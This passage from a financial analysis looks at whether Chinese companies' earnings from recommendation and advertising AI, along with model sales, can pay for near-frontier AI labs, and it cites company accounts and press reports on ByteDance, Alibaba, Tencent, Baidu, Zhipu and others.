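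Customisation also still reduces margins. A broker's note from May, *教育、大模型收入高增，经营性净现金流创历史新高* (2026), suggests that early custom work on showcase projects contributed to a small fall in gross margin in the first quarter.

iFlytek covered the gap by selling new shares to 14 investors for 4.0 billion yuan ($597 million) in April 2026. The state's national AI fund paid about 850 million yuan ($127 million) for its shares. iFlytek will spend the money on a Spark model for education, a computing platform and working capital. The state-owned phone company China Mobile is iFlytek's largest shareholder, with 9.65%, and one of its biggest customers.

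iFlytek's owners seem far more willing than Hikvision's to pay for general models. The company's dividend for 2025 was only about 240 million yuan ($36 million), and it describes itself as part of China's "national team" in AI. It trains its Spark model entirely on Chinese chips, having been on the American Entity List since 2019. The company says training on those chips is much harder than running a finished model on them. Its research money may therefore buy less progress than a rival's.

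Spark is a general model, but probably not a frontier one. iFlytek said that Spark X1.5, released in November 2025, reached at least 95% of the overall performance of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out three months earlier. iFlytek's next notable release, in April 2026, had 30 billion parameters, and the company compared it mainly with an Alibaba model of similar size. It also said that it aimed to release a flagship model in October that would be trained on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips and match the best in the industry. The April share sale raised enough to run a near-frontier lab for less than ten months.

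## The accounts of China's consumer internet companies

ByteDance made a profit of about 281 billion yuan in 2025 ($42 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar), enough to pay for 56 labs near the frontier at 5 billion yuan each. Alibaba and Tencent also make far more than the surveillance and speech companies do. But only part of these profits comes from narrow AI. The companies also now buy so many chips that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026.

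### How attention becomes revenue

When a Douyin user finishes a video, software has a fraction of a second to choose the next one. It narrows millions of videos down to a short list and predicts how likely this user is to watch each one to the end, share it or buy something from it. Then it shows the video with the best score. Some slots go to advertisements, which the app sells by auction. The auction software typically ranks advertisers by what the app can expect to earn from each:

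expected revenue per showing = payment per sale × chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a sale

Suppose a shop pays an app 30 yuan ($4.50) for each kettle sold through an advertisement. If the app shows the advertisement a thousand times to randomly chosen users, 5% click and 2% of those buy, so the app sells one kettle and earns 30 yuan. If its software can find more interested users, and 8% click and 2.5% of those buy, the same number of showings sells two kettles and earns 60 yuan.

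Ranking the videos themselves better also brings in money, because people watch for longer and see more advertisements. ByteDance's apps take up 40% of the time people in China spend in the 50 largest apps, and Tencent's take up 29%, according to 虎嗅's *字节跳动2026上半年收入1200亿美元，增速30%，赶超腾讯阿里* (2026). ByteDance earns money from that time through advertising, shopping inside its apps, and local services such as restaurant deals.

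### How much of the revenue comes from narrow AI?

The kettle example overstates the gain for a whole platform, because some buyers would have bought a kettle anyway and others would have bought one from a different advertiser on the same app.

Experimental results vary widely depending on what is removed. Researchers led by Tianshu Sun stopped Alibaba's shopping app from using personal data in its home-page recommendations for randomly chosen customers. Clicks on the recommended products fell by about 75%, and purchases by about 81%. But the experiment changed only one part of the app, and customers could still search for products, so these figures are a poor estimate of how much Alibaba as a whole would lose.

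In a study of advertising alone, Johnson, Shriver and Du found that users who had opted out of targeting on an American ad exchange brought in 52% less revenue than similar users who had not. This figure probably also overstates the effect of ending targeting across a whole market, because companies that could not target anyone would still need to advertise somewhere. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that replacing Netflix's personal recommendations with a list of popular titles would reduce viewing by 12%.

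Improving a system that already works brings smaller gains. In 2025 Kuaishou tested a new recommendation model, OneRec, against its existing software. Users with OneRec spent 0.54% more time in the main app and 1.24% more in the lighter version. Kuaishou later said its new recommendation and bidding models had raised its domestic advertising revenue by about 4% to 5% in the third quarter of that year.

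Higher costs took up most of Tencent's extra advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Advertising revenue rose 19%, or 6.8 billion yuan ($1.0 billion), to 43.0 billion yuan ($6.4 billion). In its results announcement, Tencent attributes the growth partly to better AI for targeting and recommendation and partly to higher spending by consumer-goods and local-service companies. Gross profit on advertising rose by only 10%, or 2.0 billion yuan ($303 million), because Tencent paid more to run its AI and to supply short dramas.

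A reasonable low estimate is that narrow AI produces 10% of what a platform earns from advertising and shopping, slightly less than the Netflix result. A high estimate is 50%, roughly the result from the ad exchange. The range is wide because nobody has run the decisive experiment of switching off all personal ranking on a large Chinese platform for months.

### ByteDance's revenue and profit

ByteDance is private and does not publish full accounts, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who have seen its results and spoken to reporters. The figures below combine those in 信報's *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%* and 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), which both draw on the American news site The Information. The 2024 amounts follow from the reported growth rates.

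| ByteDance | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, billion yuan | 1,039 ($155bn) | 1,340 ($200bn) | 804 ($120bn) |
| Overseas share | about 25% | 30% | more than 30% |
| Domestic revenue, billion yuan | about 779 ($116bn) | 938 ($140bn) | less than 563 ($84bn) |
| Net profit, billion yuan | 222 ($33bn) | 281 ($42bn) | 134 ($20bn) |
| Net margin | 21% | 21% | 17% |

The revenue figure is uncertain by at least a few percent. 蓝洞新消费's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026), relaying Forbes, gives $186 billion (1,246 billion yuan) for 2025.

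Reported profits differ much more. Aesop Academy, summarising a Bloomberg article, puts the 2025 figure at about $50 billion (335 billion yuan) instead of $42 billion. Both could be right if the higher figure is profit before tax. A 16% tax would reduce $50 billion to $42 billion, and that is close to the 15% rate China charges qualifying technology companies.

According to another report, ByteDance's profit fell by 70%. If that refers to 2025, profit would have fallen from $33 billion in 2024 to about $10 billion (67 billion yuan), while revenue rose by 29%. The most likely explanation is the preferred-share accounting that inflated SenseTime's losses as its valuation rose. ByteDance's valuation had reached $550 billion by early 2026, so the charge against profit could be very large. Without published accounts this is a guess, but the cash from ByteDance's business is unlikely to have fallen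 that much while revenue was growing. The $42 billion is probably the better figure for judging what ByteDance can afford.

The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports that the company's profit fell by a single-digit percentage in the first half of 2026 and attributes the fall to investment in AI. ByteDance's older businesses may therefore still have been earning more than before.

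If domestic and overseas sales were equally profitable, the home market would have produced about 197 billion yuan ($29 billion) of the 2025 profit. The true figure is probably higher, because TikTok's business in Britain, Europe and Latin America made its first profit only in 2025, on revenue of $9.1 billion (61 billion yuan). The next table applies the low and high estimates to the 197 billion yuan.

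| Share credited to narrow AI | Domestic profit, 2025 | Labs near the frontier it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, low | 20 billion yuan ($2.9bn) | 4 |
| 50%, high | 98 billion yuan ($15bn) | 20 |
| 100%, upper limit | 197 billion yuan ($29bn) | 39 |

Even the low estimate easily passes the funding test, and the true figure may be higher. If ByteDance lost 10% of its domestic revenue, it would still have to pay for most of its staff and data centres. If its costs did not change at all, its domestic profit would fall by 94 billion yuan ($14 billion), or almost half. Matching OpenAI's 2025 research budget of about 129 billion yuan would be harder, but ByteDance's entire domestic profit would cover it.

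### ByteDance's spending plans

ByteDance's spending plans for 2026 grew quickly during the year. In March, Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026) reported an AI budget of nearly 160 billion yuan ($24 billion). *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that by May the company had raised its planned capex by at least that percentage, with a larger share going to Chinese chips. If the increase was from 160 billion yuan, the new plan was at least 200 billion yuan ($30 billion). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion (469 billion yuan), compared with roughly $25 billion (168 billion yuan) in 2025.

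According to Aesop Academy's summary, ByteDance intended to pay for most of this out of profit. That would be easy if the total were 200 billion yuan, but not if it were 469 billion. If profit in the second half of the year equals profit in the first, ByteDance will earn 268 billion yuan ($40 billion) for the year, about 201 billion ($30 billion) less than the higher figure. It has since borrowed about $30 billion from banks, reportedly its largest loan ever, according to 凤凰网. The match between the loan and the shortfall is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out depreciation and ByteDance's existing savings. But the loan suggests that the company's largest plans exceed its yearly profit.

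Most of this money buys computing equipment, much of which will be used to answer users' requests or serve cloud customers. Caixin's breakdown of the 160 billion yuan gives a better idea of how much goes to the models. More than half was for chips, another 20 billion ($3.0 billion) was for upgrading language models and building applications, and 5 billion ($746 million) was for hiring AI specialists and for research and development. Even without chips, the last two items come to 25 billion yuan, five times what a lab near the frontier spends in a year.

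Caixin does not separately report the share of Seed, the team that develops ByteDance's models. Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Gemini at Google, joined in 2025 to lead its basic research. Access to computing appears to have helped ByteDance recruit. Zhou Chang, a former technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, moved to ByteDance after complaining that Alibaba had too few chips for his work.

The older business also supplies users to Doubao, the chatbot built on Seed's models. Caixin reports that Douyin sends users to Doubao at a lower cost than rivals can find them. Doubao had 227 million monthly users in December 2025, although Tencent and Alibaba spent more on advertising their chatbots. ByteDance gives up advertising space it could have sold, a cross-subsidy that does not appear in any research budget.

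TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) places the company's Seedance video models among the world's leaders, but 虎嗅 ranks its language models behind those of Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. 虎嗅 also says that ByteDance refuses to train on the outputs of rivals' models, a shortcut known as distillation. ByteDance has far more money than Moonshot, so money alone evidently does not determine which company has the best model.

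### Alibaba

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu publish quarterly accounts. In the table, core profit is each company's own adjusted operating profit, which leaves out staff share awards and investment gains. Baidu's figures exclude its video subsidiary iQiyi.

| July–September quarter, billion yuan | Core profit, 2025 | Core profit, 2026 | Capex, 2025 | Capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
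| Alibaba | 9.1 ($1.4bn) | 32.6 ($4.9bn) | 31.5 ($4.7bn) | 50.5 ($7.5bn) | −34.5 (−$5.1bn) |
| Tencent | 72.6 ($10.8bn) | 68.1 ($10.2bn) | 13.0 ($1.9bn) | 81.4 ($12.2bn) | −69.1 (−$10.3bn) |
| Baidu | 2.2 ($0.3bn) | 1.7 ($0.3bn) | 3.4 ($0.5bn) | 7.3 ($1.1bn) | −4.7 (−$0.7bn) |

In the first nine months of 2025, Alibaba was already spending more on capex (95 billion yuan, or $14 billion) than it made in core profit (about 80 billion yuan, or $12 billion). Its free cash flow was about minus 37 billion yuan (minus $5.5 billion).

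In August 2026 Alibaba announced that its net profit for the April–June quarter had fallen by 75%, from 42.4 billion yuan ($6.3 billion) to 10.4 billion ($1.6 billion). The announcement includes the figures needed to break down this fall.

| Change from April–June 2025 to April–June 2026 | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Larger loss on AI models and apps | −10.6 | −1.6 |
| All other businesses | −0.9 | −0.1 |
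| Goodwill write-downs and similar charges | −8.3 | −1.2 |
| Smaller investment gains, tax and other items | −12.1 | −1.8 |
| Fall in net profit | −31.9 | −4.8 |

Shopping barely contributed, as the e-commerce group's core profit fell 1% to 39.7 billion yuan ($5.9 billion). *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that net profit tripled to 64.5 billion yuan ($9.6 billion) in the next quarter, July–September, inflated by 73.3 billion yuan ($10.9 billion) of interest and investment gains. The company's core profit is a steadier guide, and it rose from 27.3 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) to 32.6 billion between the two quarters.

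The e-commerce group could support a large lab. At its April–June rate, it would bring in 159 billion yuan ($24 billion) a year. Assuming the shops need 40 billion ($6 billion) of that for warehouses, ordinary servers and other expenses, 119 billion ($18 billion) would remain, enough for about 24 labs near the frontier or most of OpenAI's research budget. About 80% of the group's revenue comes from its businesses in China, so this is mainly evidence about the home market.

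Alibaba already spends a lot of this money on AI. The unit that contains its Qwen model lab, consumer chatbot and office assistant lost 13.9 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) in April–June and 10.5 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in July–September. At that pace it would lose 49 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) a year, nearly ten times the cost of a lab near the frontier. The loss is larger than the cost of developing models because it includes the computing used to answer users of the free chatbot. The chatbot also sends some users to Alibaba's shops, so part of the loss is a cost of selling goods.

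Capital spending is the larger strain. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) reports that Alibaba attributed the rise to faster expansion of computing capacity, more expensive chip components, additional ordinary processors for AI agents, and the timing of purchases. Alibaba's free cash flow over the two quarters was minus 79 billion yuan ($12 billion). Its August share sale raised 69 billion yuan ($10 billion), which covered most of that.

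Alibaba sold the shares even though it held 475 billion yuan ($71 billion) in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June. The sale let it keep that money while it built data centres, many of them for outside customers who pay for the computing they use. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI computing equipment to pay for itself within three years. He also said that investment would peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and that cash flow would turn positive in the second half of 2028. Alibaba might lower its long-term targets, he said, because governments were changing their rules on computing exports.

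### Tencent

Tencent entered 2026 with much more spare cash. In the first nine months of 2025 it made 211 billion yuan ($32 billion) of core profit and spent 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) on capex. Its free cash flow for all of 2025 was roughly 180 billion yuan ($27 billion).

Narrow AI accounts for much less of Tencent's profit than of ByteDance's. Games brought in 66.5 billion yuan ($9.9 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, including 47.6 billion ($7.1 billion) from China. People pay to play with friends or to own a character's costume, which has little to do with ranking systems. Advertising produced 22.6 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) of gross profit that quarter, about a fifth of Tencent's total. At that rate, crediting narrow AI with 10% of advertising's gross profit gives 9 billion yuan a year ($1.3 billion), slightly less than the cost of two labs, and crediting it with 50% gives 45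 billion ($6.7 billion). Both figures are too high because gross profit doesn't deduct the costs of research, sales and administration.

Tencent is unusually open about what its AI products cost. Its core profit in the third quarter was 68.1 billion yuan, and would have been 83.3 billion ($12.4 billion) without its new AI products, mainly its Hy models, the Yuanbao chatbot and several assistants. The products cost 15.2 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) more than they brought in that quarter, about as much as a lab near the frontier spends in three years. The same calculation for a year earlier gives a loss of between 4 and 5 billion yuan ($600 million to $750 million).

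This is the clearest case of a cross-subsidy in any of the accounts, and Tencent can afford it. Excluding the new products, core profit grew by 8%. The spending also seems to have produced a good model. Tencent released Hy4 in November 2026 and says it ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a public ranking of how well models carry out real tasks.

Tencent's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan because the company paid for a lot of computing in advance. Without those payments, it would have been plus 16.9 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). The prepayments therefore came to 86 billion yuan ($13 billion). Tencent has already spent this money but will receive the computing in later quarters, so the third quarter overstates the usual quarterly cost.

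The change is clearer in Tencent's savings. In September 2025, the company had 102 billion yuan ($15 billion) more in cash and deposits than it owed. A year later, it owed 14 billion yuan ($2.0 billion) more than it had in cash and deposits.

### Baidu

Baidu was once the obvious example of narrow AI paying for general AI, because it used machine learning to rank pages and advertisements in its search engine long before it built a chatbot. Its advertising income is now shrinking, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 11.9 billion yuan ($1.8 billion), down 22% from a year earlier. 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) reports that Baidu's main app also lost 104 million of its 708 million monthly users.

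Baidu's own AI is one cause, because an AI search page answers the question directly, which leaves less room for advertisements and less reason to click on them. Baidu says it has deliberately put users' experience ahead of short-term income while it changes its search engine, though it also blames the economy and competition. A general model can therefore damage the narrow business that pays for it. The funding test does not include this risk because it holds the older business fixed.

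Cloud revenue has roughly replaced the lost advertising revenue, but not the lost profit, because selling computing requires chips, buildings and electricity for each new customer. 凤凰网财经 calculates that Baidu's gross margin fell to 39.4%, from 47.3% a year earlier. Baidu's quarterly core profit of 1.7 billion yuan, after existing research spending, would come to 6.8 billion yuan ($1.0 billion) a year. That could support one more lab near the frontier if Baidu needed no new equipment, but its capital expenditure was 7.3 billion yuan in that quarter alone.

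Baidu has therefore borrowed more. Its bank loans doubled from about 26 billion yuan ($3.9 billion) at the end of 2025 to about 51 billion ($7.6 billion) nine months later. It still held 277 billion yuan ($41 billion) in cash and investments, much of it presumably saved from better years in advertising. Baidu can thus use past earnings from narrow AI to pay for its models for several more years, even if its current advertising revenue can't cover them. It is doubtful that Baidu will earn the money back, since some investors think its Ernie models have fallen behind those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

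### Meituan, Xiaomi, Kuaishou and miHoYo

Several smaller consumer companies have also begun training large models. Meituan, which delivers meals and sells restaurant deals, uses narrow AI to match orders with couriers and rank restaurants. In September 2025 it released LongCat-Flash, an open-weight language model with 560 billion parameters. Meituan could easily have paid for a lab out of its 2024 adjusted profit of 43.8 billion yuan ($6.5 billion). But in the quarter it released the model, it made an adjusted loss of 16.0 billion yuan ($2.4 billion), so it had to cover both the loss and the research from savings of about 140 billion yuan ($21 billion).

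Xiaomi earns most of its revenue from phones, appliances and cars, but it also sells advertising and other services on its devices. This internet business brought in 34.1 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2024, about a third of it abroad, with a gross margin of 77%. At that margin, the domestic part yielded about 18 billion yuan ($2.6 billion) of gross profit. Xiaomi released its first MiMo language model in April 2025 and planned to spend about a quarter of that year's 30 billion yuan research budget on AI. This sum, about 7.5 billion yuan ($1.1 billion), is more than a lab near the frontier costs, but it also covered AI for cars and household devices.

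Kuaishou comes closest to being a pure narrow AI business, since almost all of its income depends on ranking short videos, livestreams and advertisements. It made an adjusted profit of 17.7 billion yuan ($2.6 billion) in 2024, nearly all of it in China. If 10% of this profit is credited to narrow AI, that share would pay for about a third of a lab. If 50% is, it would pay for almost two. Kuaishou has concentrated on its Kling video generator.

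miHoYo, the private company behind the game *Genshin Impact*, had revenue of about 27 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) and profit of about 16 billion ($2.4 billion) in 2022, the last year with widely cited figures. It could pay for about three labs at that level of profit. But the money comes from players who buy characters, many of them outside China, so it is evidence that games can fund general models and says little about narrow AI.

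### Slow spending and price wars

These calculations all assume that profits hold up. Lee argues in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that weak profits at China's largest technology companies limit what they can invest, citing the 75% fall in Alibaba's profit and the decline in Baidu's. Lee also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China's large cloud companies earn 90% to 95% of their revenue at home. So they cannot easily make up for weak Chinese demand with sales abroad.

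Alibaba's accounts show the weak demand. Its income from merchants' advertising and commissions fell by 7% in April–June 2026. This income would have grown by 1% without a change in how Alibaba accounts for merchants' marketing incentives. Alibaba attributed the weak result to slower sales growth on its sites. 虎嗅 estimates that growth in the value of goods sold through ByteDance's Chinese apps slowed from nearly 30% in 2025 to about 15% in the first half of 2026, and that growth in local services slowed from 50% to about 30%. ByteDance lowered its yearly targets for both.

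Price wars have reduced these companies' profits more than slow consumer spending has. In 2025 Alibaba, Meituan and the retailer JD.com competed to deliver meals and groceries within an hour, and each spent heavily on discounts and couriers. Mainly because of this competition, Alibaba's core profit for July–September was 31.5 billion yuan ($4.7 billion) lower than a year earlier. Meituan's main business went from a profit of 14.6 billion yuan to a loss of 14.1 billion, a change of 28.7 billion ($4.3 billion). Alibaba and Meituan each gave up enough profit in one quarter to run a lab near the frontier for more than five years. Alibaba's fall in profit was three times the loss that its AI unit made in the same quarter of 2026.

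Alibaba says the worst is over. 程 (2026) reports in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* that core profit in e-commerce rose 243% in July–September 2026, that losses on fast delivery kept narrowing, and that Alibaba held its share of that market. The 243% overstates the recovery, because it compares the quarter with the worst of the price war. Still, Alibaba's total core profit before AI losses was 43 billion yuan ($6.4 billion), slightly above the 41 billion ($6.1 billion) of core profit it made two years earlier, before the price war. More of the profit now comes from cloud computing and less from shopping.

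Tencent's domestic games revenue grew by 11% and its advertising revenue by 19% in the same weak economy, which also weakens the objection. Households that put off buying a refrigerator may still play games and watch videos, and merchants with unsold goods may advertise more, so the objection fits shopping and delivery better than entertainment.

How much this objection matters depends on how much frontier development costs. If ByteDance's domestic profit halved, it would still be 98 billion yuan, about twenty times what a lab near the frontier needs. Alibaba and Tencent could also fund such a lab by a wide margin. The objection is serious for Baidu and Meituan, whose latest profits would not reliably pay for even one lab. It is also serious for the largest companies if staying competitive means spending 200 billion to 470 billion yuan a year on data centres, as ByteDance has considered.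 At that level of spending, a price war on the scale of 2025's could force a company to borrow or build less.

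## What customers pay Chinese labs for their models

Independent labs such as Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax depend on investors' money and on selling their models. These sales grew very quickly in 2026 but do not yet cover the cost of staying near the frontier. By September the leading Chinese developers had combined annual recurring revenue (ARR) of about 74 billion yuan ($11 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar), compared with about 704 billion yuan ($105 billion) for OpenAI and Anthropic together.

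### Revenue and gross profit by company

The figures come from Rhodium Group and Epoch AI. Rhodium's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) finds that Chinese AI firms are still far behind American ones in revenue and profitability, and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives Rhodium's estimates by company. Epoch AI's estimates come from *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (October 2026), by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises that report's main finding, and Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* gives the details.

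| ARR, billion yuan | Rhodium, March–August 2026 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 26.8 ($4.0bn) | 26.8 ($4.0bn) |
| Alibaba | 16.1 ($2.4bn) | 16.1 ($2.4bn) |
| Zhipu | 12.1 ($1.8bn) | 12.1 ($1.8bn) |
| Moonshot | 6.7 ($1.0bn) | 6.7 ($1.0bn) |
| MiniMax | 5.4 ($0.8bn) | 5.4 ($0.8bn) |
| DeepSeek | 3.4 ($0.5bn) | 6.7 ($1.0bn) |

Both groups probably relied on the same company statements and press reports, so their agreement on five companies is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports Rhodium's total as $10.7 billion, including Kuaishou, and gives a slightly lower figure for Zhipu, $1.6 billion.

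Rhodium's figure for DeepSeek fits the company's known sales better. Zhang reported in *报道：DeepSeek开始筹备上市，年度经常性收入达4亿至5亿美元* that people familiar with the business put its ARR at $400 million to $500 million in July. Huang (2026) reported in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* that DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was only about 475 million yuan ($71 million). An ARR of $1 billion means 558 million yuan a month, more than DeepSeek had earned in those seven months. Sales may have grown that much by September, since Zhipu's ARR rose about twentyfold between January and August, but that would be extraordinary growth for one summer.

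The totals are also less comparable than they appear, though the differences in what they count are far too small to explain a tenfold gap. Zhang says the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models, while EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) says they also include cloud computing and related businesses. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, point out that Anthropic counts the full price of models sold through cloud platforms, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share.

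Gross profit matters more than revenue for research budgets. The next table multiplies each lab's ARR by its latest gross margin and compares the result with the 5 billion yuan a year that a lab near the frontier needs. The margins are Rhodium's estimates for DeepSeek in July and reported figures for Zhipu and MiniMax in the first half of 2026.

| Lab | Gross margin | Gross profit at current ARR | Share of one lab's yearly bill |
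|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 26% | 3.2 billion yuan ($475m) | 64% |
| DeepSeek, Rhodium's ARR | 45% | 1.5 billion yuan ($225m) | 30% |
| DeepSeek, Epoch AI's ARR | 45% | 3.0 billion yuan ($450m) | 60% |
| MiniMax | 18% | 1.0 billion yuan ($143m) | 19% |

These shares are generous because they leave out sales and administration costs, include foreign customers, and extrapolate from one good month to a full year. Still, Zhipu is now earning gross profit about six times as fast as in the first half of 2026, when it made 252 million yuan ($38 million). If its margin matched the 65% that Rhodium estimates for Anthropic, its sales would already cover the bill and leave about 2.8 billion yuan ($420 million) for other costs.

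### Consumer apps

MiniMax's apps include Talkie, where people chat with invented characters, and the Hailuo video generator. In the first nine months of 2025, the apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users, of whom 1.77 million, or about 6%, paid. The apps' gross margin was 4.7%.

That left almost nothing for research. MiniMax's total revenue for the period was $53.4 million (358 million yuan), according to *Who Has the Hardest Fist in China's AI Valuation Race?*, and China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) attributes 71% of it to consumer apps. The apps therefore made a gross profit of about $1.8 million (12 million yuan) in nine months, enough to fund a lab near the frontier for less than a day. Even this profit depended partly on advertising in Talkie, which brought in about a fifth of the company's revenue.

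How little each paying user spends is a bigger problem for Chinese labs than the share of users who pay. About 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025, and OpenAI spent $3.9 billion (26 billion yuan) answering the rest, but those who paid spent more than Chinese labs' paying users. ChatGPT's Plus subscription costs $20 a month (134 yuan), while Hailuo's standard package costs as little as 55 yuan ($8) and Zhipu's chatbot subscription about 79 yuan ($12).

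Inside China, a small lab also has to compete with free products from much larger companies. Zhang, citing the data firm QuestMobile, puts Doubao at about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen app at 170 million and DeepSeek at 130 million. ByteDance lets people use its Seedance video model inside Doubao, according to AI Proem's *How to understand China's LLMs as a business*, an account of conversations with people in the industry. Someone who can make videos there for free has little reason to subscribe to Hailuo.

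Consumer sales may still become important. Morgan Stanley expects consumer AI in China to bring in 294 billion yuan ($44 billion) a year by 2030. For now, MiniMax's sales to businesses are growing faster. They rose eightfold to $73.9 million (495 million yuan) in the first half of 2026, while its consumer revenue doubled to $42.6 million (285 million yuan).

### API sales and open weights

Most of those business sales go through an API. Customers usually pay per token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one, with separate prices for the text they send and the text the model writes.

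Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash shows how quickly open weights bring in rival sellers. Zhipu released the model's weights on August 26, 2026, and the same day offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models and the companies that run them. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports a price of $0.15 (1 yuan) per million input tokens. Other companies were selling the model within hours. There were 12 a day later and 26 by September 15, eight of which charged less than Zhipu.

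In those 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Some of that decline was inevitable, because Zhipu had little competition on the first day. But its daily traffic also fell by 70%, while competitors' traffic grew enough to raise total use of the model by 17%.

A company that only runs Zhipu's model has to cover its chips, electricity and staff. Zhipu has to cover those and the development of its next model. If Zhipu raises its price to pay for research, customers can use the same model through another company. Competition therefore pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, which leaves little for training.

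Outside companies also handled about 75% of OpenRouter traffic for Zhipu's GLM-5 and 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on one day in September, EconoTimes reports. Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. That share seems too low for the whole market, because combined with Epoch AI's own figure of $1 billion for DeepSeek's ARR, it would put yearly spending on DeepSeek's models at $12.5 billion (84 billion yuan), more than the six Chinese companies' combined ARR. The 8% may describe a narrower market such as OpenRouter, which attracts developers who can easily switch to a cheaper supplier. A company that has built its software around Zhipu's own service is less likely to switch.

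MiniMax's accounts show the pressure on prices more broadly. Its business services had a gross margin of 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025. In the first half of 2026 they made up 63% of sales, and the company's overall margin was 17.9%. Unless the consumer apps had a negative gross margin, the margin on business services was at most about 28%. Huxiu's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) attributes this to price competition and gives the example of MiniMax's M3 model. Customers complained in June about a new way of charging for it, and MiniMax permanently halved the API price.

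Zhipu's API margin rose from 18.9% in 2025 to 24.6% in the first half of 2026. Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI* reports that Zhipu had cut the cost of producing each token by 80% since the start of the year. Efficiency gains can therefore protect a margin for a while, but competitors running the same model can copy some of them.

Some developers have responded by keeping their newer models closed. Alibaba offers Qwen3.6-Plus only through its own cloud, and Zhipu has kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes both decisions to the companies' need to make money. Neither has given up open weights altogether, since free models attract developers who may later become paying customers.

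Open weights are a much smaller problem for a company that owns a cloud. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money* notes that Alibaba's model platform sells GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models alongside its own Qwen. Alibaba earns money from the computing whichever model the customer chooses. At ByteDance, a general model is bringing money into a narrow AI business, advertising. Its Seedance model has made short dramas very cheap to produce. About 128,000 came out in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025, and more than 95% were AI-generated. Their producers then buy advertisements on Douyin to find viewers, and one person in the industry put their peak spending at about 120 million yuan ($18 million) a day.

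### Custom systems for governments and state firms

Zhipu used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines. Its customers included government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, which often don't want to send sensitive data to someone else's cloud. In 2025, for example, it worked with a city-owned investment company in Hangzhou on models for public transport, flood control, and road and bridge maintenance.

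These projects brought in 73.7% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025, at a gross margin of 48.8%, more than twice the margin on its API. Their share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. Zhipu said the costs of delivering and maintaining such systems are fairly rigid, which limits the benefits of growth. The vision firms had the same problem with their city projects.

The margin on this work also fell, from 66.0% in 2024 to 38% in the first half of 2026. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributes the drop in 2025 to the extra staff and other resources that Zhipu needed to meet customers' demands.

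Zhipu's decision looks less drastic in yuan than as a share of revenue. Installed systems brought in about 129 million yuan ($19 million) in the first half of 2026, compared with roughly 160 million ($24 million) a year earlier. Their share fell sharply mainly because cloud revenue grew so much, to 825 million yuan ($123 million). The second half may also be stronger, as it usually is at iFlytek.

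Zhipu's old business of installing systems could not have paid for frontier research in any case. Fortune (2026) reports that Zhipu's total revenue for 2025 was 724 million yuan ($108 million), so installed systems brought in about 534 million ($80 million) and a gross profit of 260 million ($39 million). That profit would cover 5% of one lab's yearly frontier research costs. To cover all of them at the same margin, Zhipu would have needed about 19 times as many projects.

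Alibaba and ByteDance still compete for this work. Alibaba's cloud business is training medical imaging models with Tongji Hospital, and ByteDance's cloud business is building models for an investment bank. Both companies already have large sales teams and many business customers, and a project that earns little by itself can lead to years of cloud revenue.

### Licensing

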